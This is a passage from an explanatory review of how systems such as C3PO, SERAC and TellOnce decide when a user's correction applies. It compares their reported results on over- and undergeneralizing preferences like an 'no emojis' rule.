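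The published test couldn't reveal this kind of error. GPT-4 wrote both the training and the test requests, using the same categories, so a wrong guess about where the feedback applied would appear in both, and the model would score well for learning the wrong boundary. The feedback was also designed to apply only in some contexts, whereas a user who deletes an emoji doesn't say where the objection applies. C3PO therefore showed that a model can learn a scope that someone has described, but not that it can infer the scope of an objection.

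In *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of learning from written feedback, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) warn that models trained on critiques may learn to follow them even when the critiques are wrong. They also warn that a poor lesson stored in an agent's memory can spread the mistake to later tasks.

People can inspect examples much more easily than a model's weights. C3PO used 960 near-scope requests for each piece of feedback, far too many for most users to read, but they came from 32 categories. A user could look at one borderline request from each category and correct the wrong ones before training. This would take some of the user's time, since it is a way of asking them about scope with concrete cases. Stephan and colleagues didn't test such a review. The review would also show only the boundary that the examples describe. The trained model may learn a different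 one, so someone would still have to test it on new cases.

Some preferences may be hard to convey even with good examples. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, tested how well one language model could convey a concept to another. The first model labelled texts according to an instruction. The second saw only the texts and labels and tried to reconstruct the instruction. The first model then used the reconstructed instruction to label new texts. The test measured how closely these labels matched those produced with the original instruction.

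In a study of 1,200 concepts, those based on local patterns, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise, were conveyed well to models. Concepts tied to identity and social groups, such as a comedian's voice, were not, and the study's projections suggest that larger models won't fully solve this. Adding examples helped little. People had moderate to high agreement on 76 percent of the concepts that the models struggled with, so most of those concepts weren't too vague for people to apply. These results suggest that "No emojis" should be easy to convey, but "Don't sound so familiar with my boss" may be much harder, whether the user explains it or the system collects examples.

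### Checking whether a stored correction applies

A system can also leave the model as it is and store corrections separately. This idea comes partly from model editing, which tries to change a trained model's answers on a particular point, such as who holds a political office, without changing its other answers. *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) introduced SERAC, which adds three parts to an existing model: a list of corrections, a scope classifier, and a small second model that answers when a correction applies.

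For each new request x, the classifier estimates the probability g(z, x) that x falls within the scope of each stored correction z. SERAC takes the correction with the highest probability. If that probability is at least 0.5, the second model answers using the correction. Otherwise the original model answers without it.

The classifier learns from corrections paired with requests that someone has labelled as inside or outside their scope. It estimates the probability g that a correction applies to a request, and its loss is −log g if the request is in scope and −log(1 − g) if it isn't. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.9 that the emoji rule applies to an email asking the boss for a day off, 0.4 for the chat with the teammate, and 0.01 for the question about vaccines. If only the email is in scope, the losses are about 0.11, 0.51 and 0.01. The near-scope chat therefore contributes most to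 the loss, and the vaccine question has almost no effect on training.

A threshold of 0.5 also treats both errors as equally bad. In the earlier emoji example, where the harms were unequal, the right threshold was about 0.29. At a probability of 0.4, an assistant using 0.29 would leave the emoji out of the teammate's chat, while one using SERAC's 0.5 would allow it. A developer could change the threshold without retraining the classifier, but only if its probabilities are accurate.

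On a set of hard factual questions, SERAC made the intended change in 91 percent of in-scope cases, compared with 52 percent for the best alternative. It also changed 3 percent of the answers it should have left alone. In a fact-checking test, its classifier excluded 99.3 percent of easy out-of-scope claims but only 70.6 percent of hard ones. In one hard case, the correction covered American football results from 1995 to 2018, and the claim was about 1995 to 2017.

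The scope of a preference depends on the person, whereas anyone can usually check whether a fact bears on a claim. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that the correct scope of a correction "may be unknown or ambiguous", so they train on examples whose scope someone has already decided. In their test closest to preferences, they changed a chatbot's opinion on a topic, such as making it dislike bananas. SERAC did almost perfectly, but the out-of-scope requests were about entirely different topics, such as the end of *Game of Thrones*. The test included no deliberately difficult cases near the edge of the scope, such as a question about banana bread.

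### Turning a correction into a rule with conditions

*TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to coding agents, which edit files and run programs for a user. Its system turns a correction into a written rule and later checks whether the agent followed it.

A language model looks for a possible correction in the user's latest message. If it finds one, it reads the recent conversation to work out what the user rejected, what was still acceptable, and whether the correction should last. For example, "In this project, do not add new dependencies" creates a rule for the project, but "For this refactor only, add no dependencies" is temporary and creates no lasting rule. The system records the behaviour, scope, conditions and exceptions, and supports each change with the user's own words. It also compares the result with existing rules so that it can revise one instead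 of adding a conflicting one.

If a rule's meaning or scope is still unclear, the system keeps the rule inactive or doesn't create it. This prevents the system from applying a bad guess everywhere, but the user may have to repeat the objection.

TellOnce next tries to write a check for each clear rule. Ordinary code can check simple rules, such as a word limit, while others need a language model. For each check, the system generates three to nine test cases, including some where the agent follows the rule, some where it breaks it, and at least one where the rule doesn't apply. A separate model call labels these cases without seeing the expected answers, and the system activates the check only if all the labels match. If no check passes after three rounds of revision, the rule still guides the agent, but the system doesn't check it.

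Suppose a user asks the agent to preserve comments in one project that explain why a workaround is needed. The code in that project retries a connection once, and a comment explains that an old proxy closes idle connections. If the agent later keeps the retry but deletes the explanation, the check fails and the agent is asked to restore it. The agent can reword the comment, and the rule doesn't apply to edits in other projects.

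### What the compliance figures measured

Zhou and colleagues tested whether remembering a correction was enough. From about two months of one person's work with coding agents, they collected 142 cases in which the user objected to something the agent had done. They built 19 tasks from these cases, with 29 checks of whether the agent followed the user's preferences, and used the remaining 123 cases to build the stores of rules and memories. Six models attempted the tasks.

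| What the agent received | Checks passed |
|---|---|
| No rules | 31.6% |
| Memories retrieved by Mem0 | 42.5% |
| All rules as text | 55.0% |
| Only the relevant rules as text | 54.0% |
| Relevant rules with scope and checking criteria | 70.1% |

Removing the irrelevant rules made no real difference, but the last version gained 16 points. That version included both an explicit statement of when each rule applied and a check on the agent's work, so this comparison can't show which one helped. The figures also come from a single user, whose preferences may be unusually easy or hard to follow.

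A later experiment partly separates the two. It tested three models on two sets of tasks, using the same learned rules throughout and simulated users who had given corrections earlier. Showing the agent only the relevant rules reduced the share of questions with a violation by 1.0 to 4.8 percentage points. Adding checks and revisions reduced it by another 15 to 16 points on one set of tasks and by 0.7 to 2.7 points on the other. Most of the gain on the first set came from checking and revising the agent's work, not from selecting the right rules. The experiment had no version with the written scopes removed, so it is still unclear how much stating a scope helps.

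These tests mainly measured undergeneralization. Only breaking a preference that applied counted as a violation, so an agent that followed every rule everywhere could get an excellent score. TellOnce's task scores stayed within about 1.6 points of the best alternative, so it probably wasn't applying rules where they did serious damage. But milder overgeneralization, such as leaving an emoji out of a message to a friend, wouldn't lower a task score.

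Separate tests of TellOnce's parts do provide some evidence about overgeneralization. Zhou and colleagues wrote 192 instructions that varied in how long they should last, where they applied and how clear their conditions were. The system accepted 113 of the 120 instructions that should have lasted, and made no lasting rules from the 48 temporary ones or the 24 with unclear conditions. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, it set aside only 18 of the 24 unclear ones.

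The system selected rules less accurately as the collection grew. With 47 rules, 84.8 percent of those it selected for a task were relevant, and it found 93.3 percent of the relevant ones. With 497 rules, these figures fell to 70.2 and 80.0 percent. An agent that reads the conditions of a selected rule might still ignore it if it doesn't fit the task.

### Rules that users can change

A written rule lets a user see the scope that the system inferred. Someone who reads "no emojis in work messages" can reply that the rule should apply only to messages to the boss, and TellOnce can revise it for later tasks. TellOnce treats "be detailed this time" as a one-time exception to a preference for short answers, and "from now on, be more detailed" as a change to that preference. It removes a requirement only when the user explicitly withdraws it.

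Such changes can still go wrong. In 16 corrections from real logs, the system chose the right kind of update 15 times, but chose both the right kind of update and the right rule only 13 times. Most errors involved several similar rules. A user who tries to narrow the emoji rule might therefore narrow a rule about jokes instead, and would notice only by reading the collection or seeing the emoji again.

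*Closing the Feedback Loop* (2026) argues that many systems put too much effort into extracting rules and too little into managing them afterwards. Some systems never gather further evidence about a stored tip from later tasks, and they merge or overwrite old tips without retiring them. The paper also cites a benchmark in which curated instructions raised agents' success by 16.2 percentage points, while instructions the agents wrote themselves lowered it by 1.3 points. The instructions covered how to do tasks, not personal preferences, and the two sets could have differed in much more than scope. Still, the result is a reason to let people review the rules a system writes.

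### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Who sets the scope | Main cost | What the tests measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| C3PO | The user's sentence, then GPT-4's examples | Hundreds of examples and a training run for each piece of feedback | Both errors, on requests GPT-4 wrote |
| SLIFT | A language model that compares the feedback with the original request | Training, a check of each draft and occasional revisions | Quality of answers, but neither error directly |
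| SERAC | Whoever labels the classifier's training examples | Labelled examples and a check of each request | Both errors, mainly for facts |
| TellOnce | The user's words, as a language model interprets them | Extra model calls to learn, select and check rules | Mainly undergeneralization |

The methods also differ in how much work it takes to fix a wrong scope. With C3PO, a developer can remove the extra weights for one preference, but narrowing that preference means writing new examples and training again. With SERAC, deleting a correction from the list ends its effect immediately, though the classifier may make the same mistake with the next one. TellOnce needs only a sentence from the user, provided that it changes the right rule. A general instruction to be selective takes less work than any of these, but it can also suppress preferences that should apply.

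A stored rule seems the better first choice for a preference that depends on the recipient, such as the emoji rule, because the user can correct the scope without retraining anything. C3PO is more suitable when a developer already knows the scope and doesn't want to add a rule to every prompt. Overgeneralization would also be fairly easy to measure with TellOnce, because its checks already identify cases where a rule doesn't apply. A test could include more of those cases and count how often the agent follows the rule anyway.
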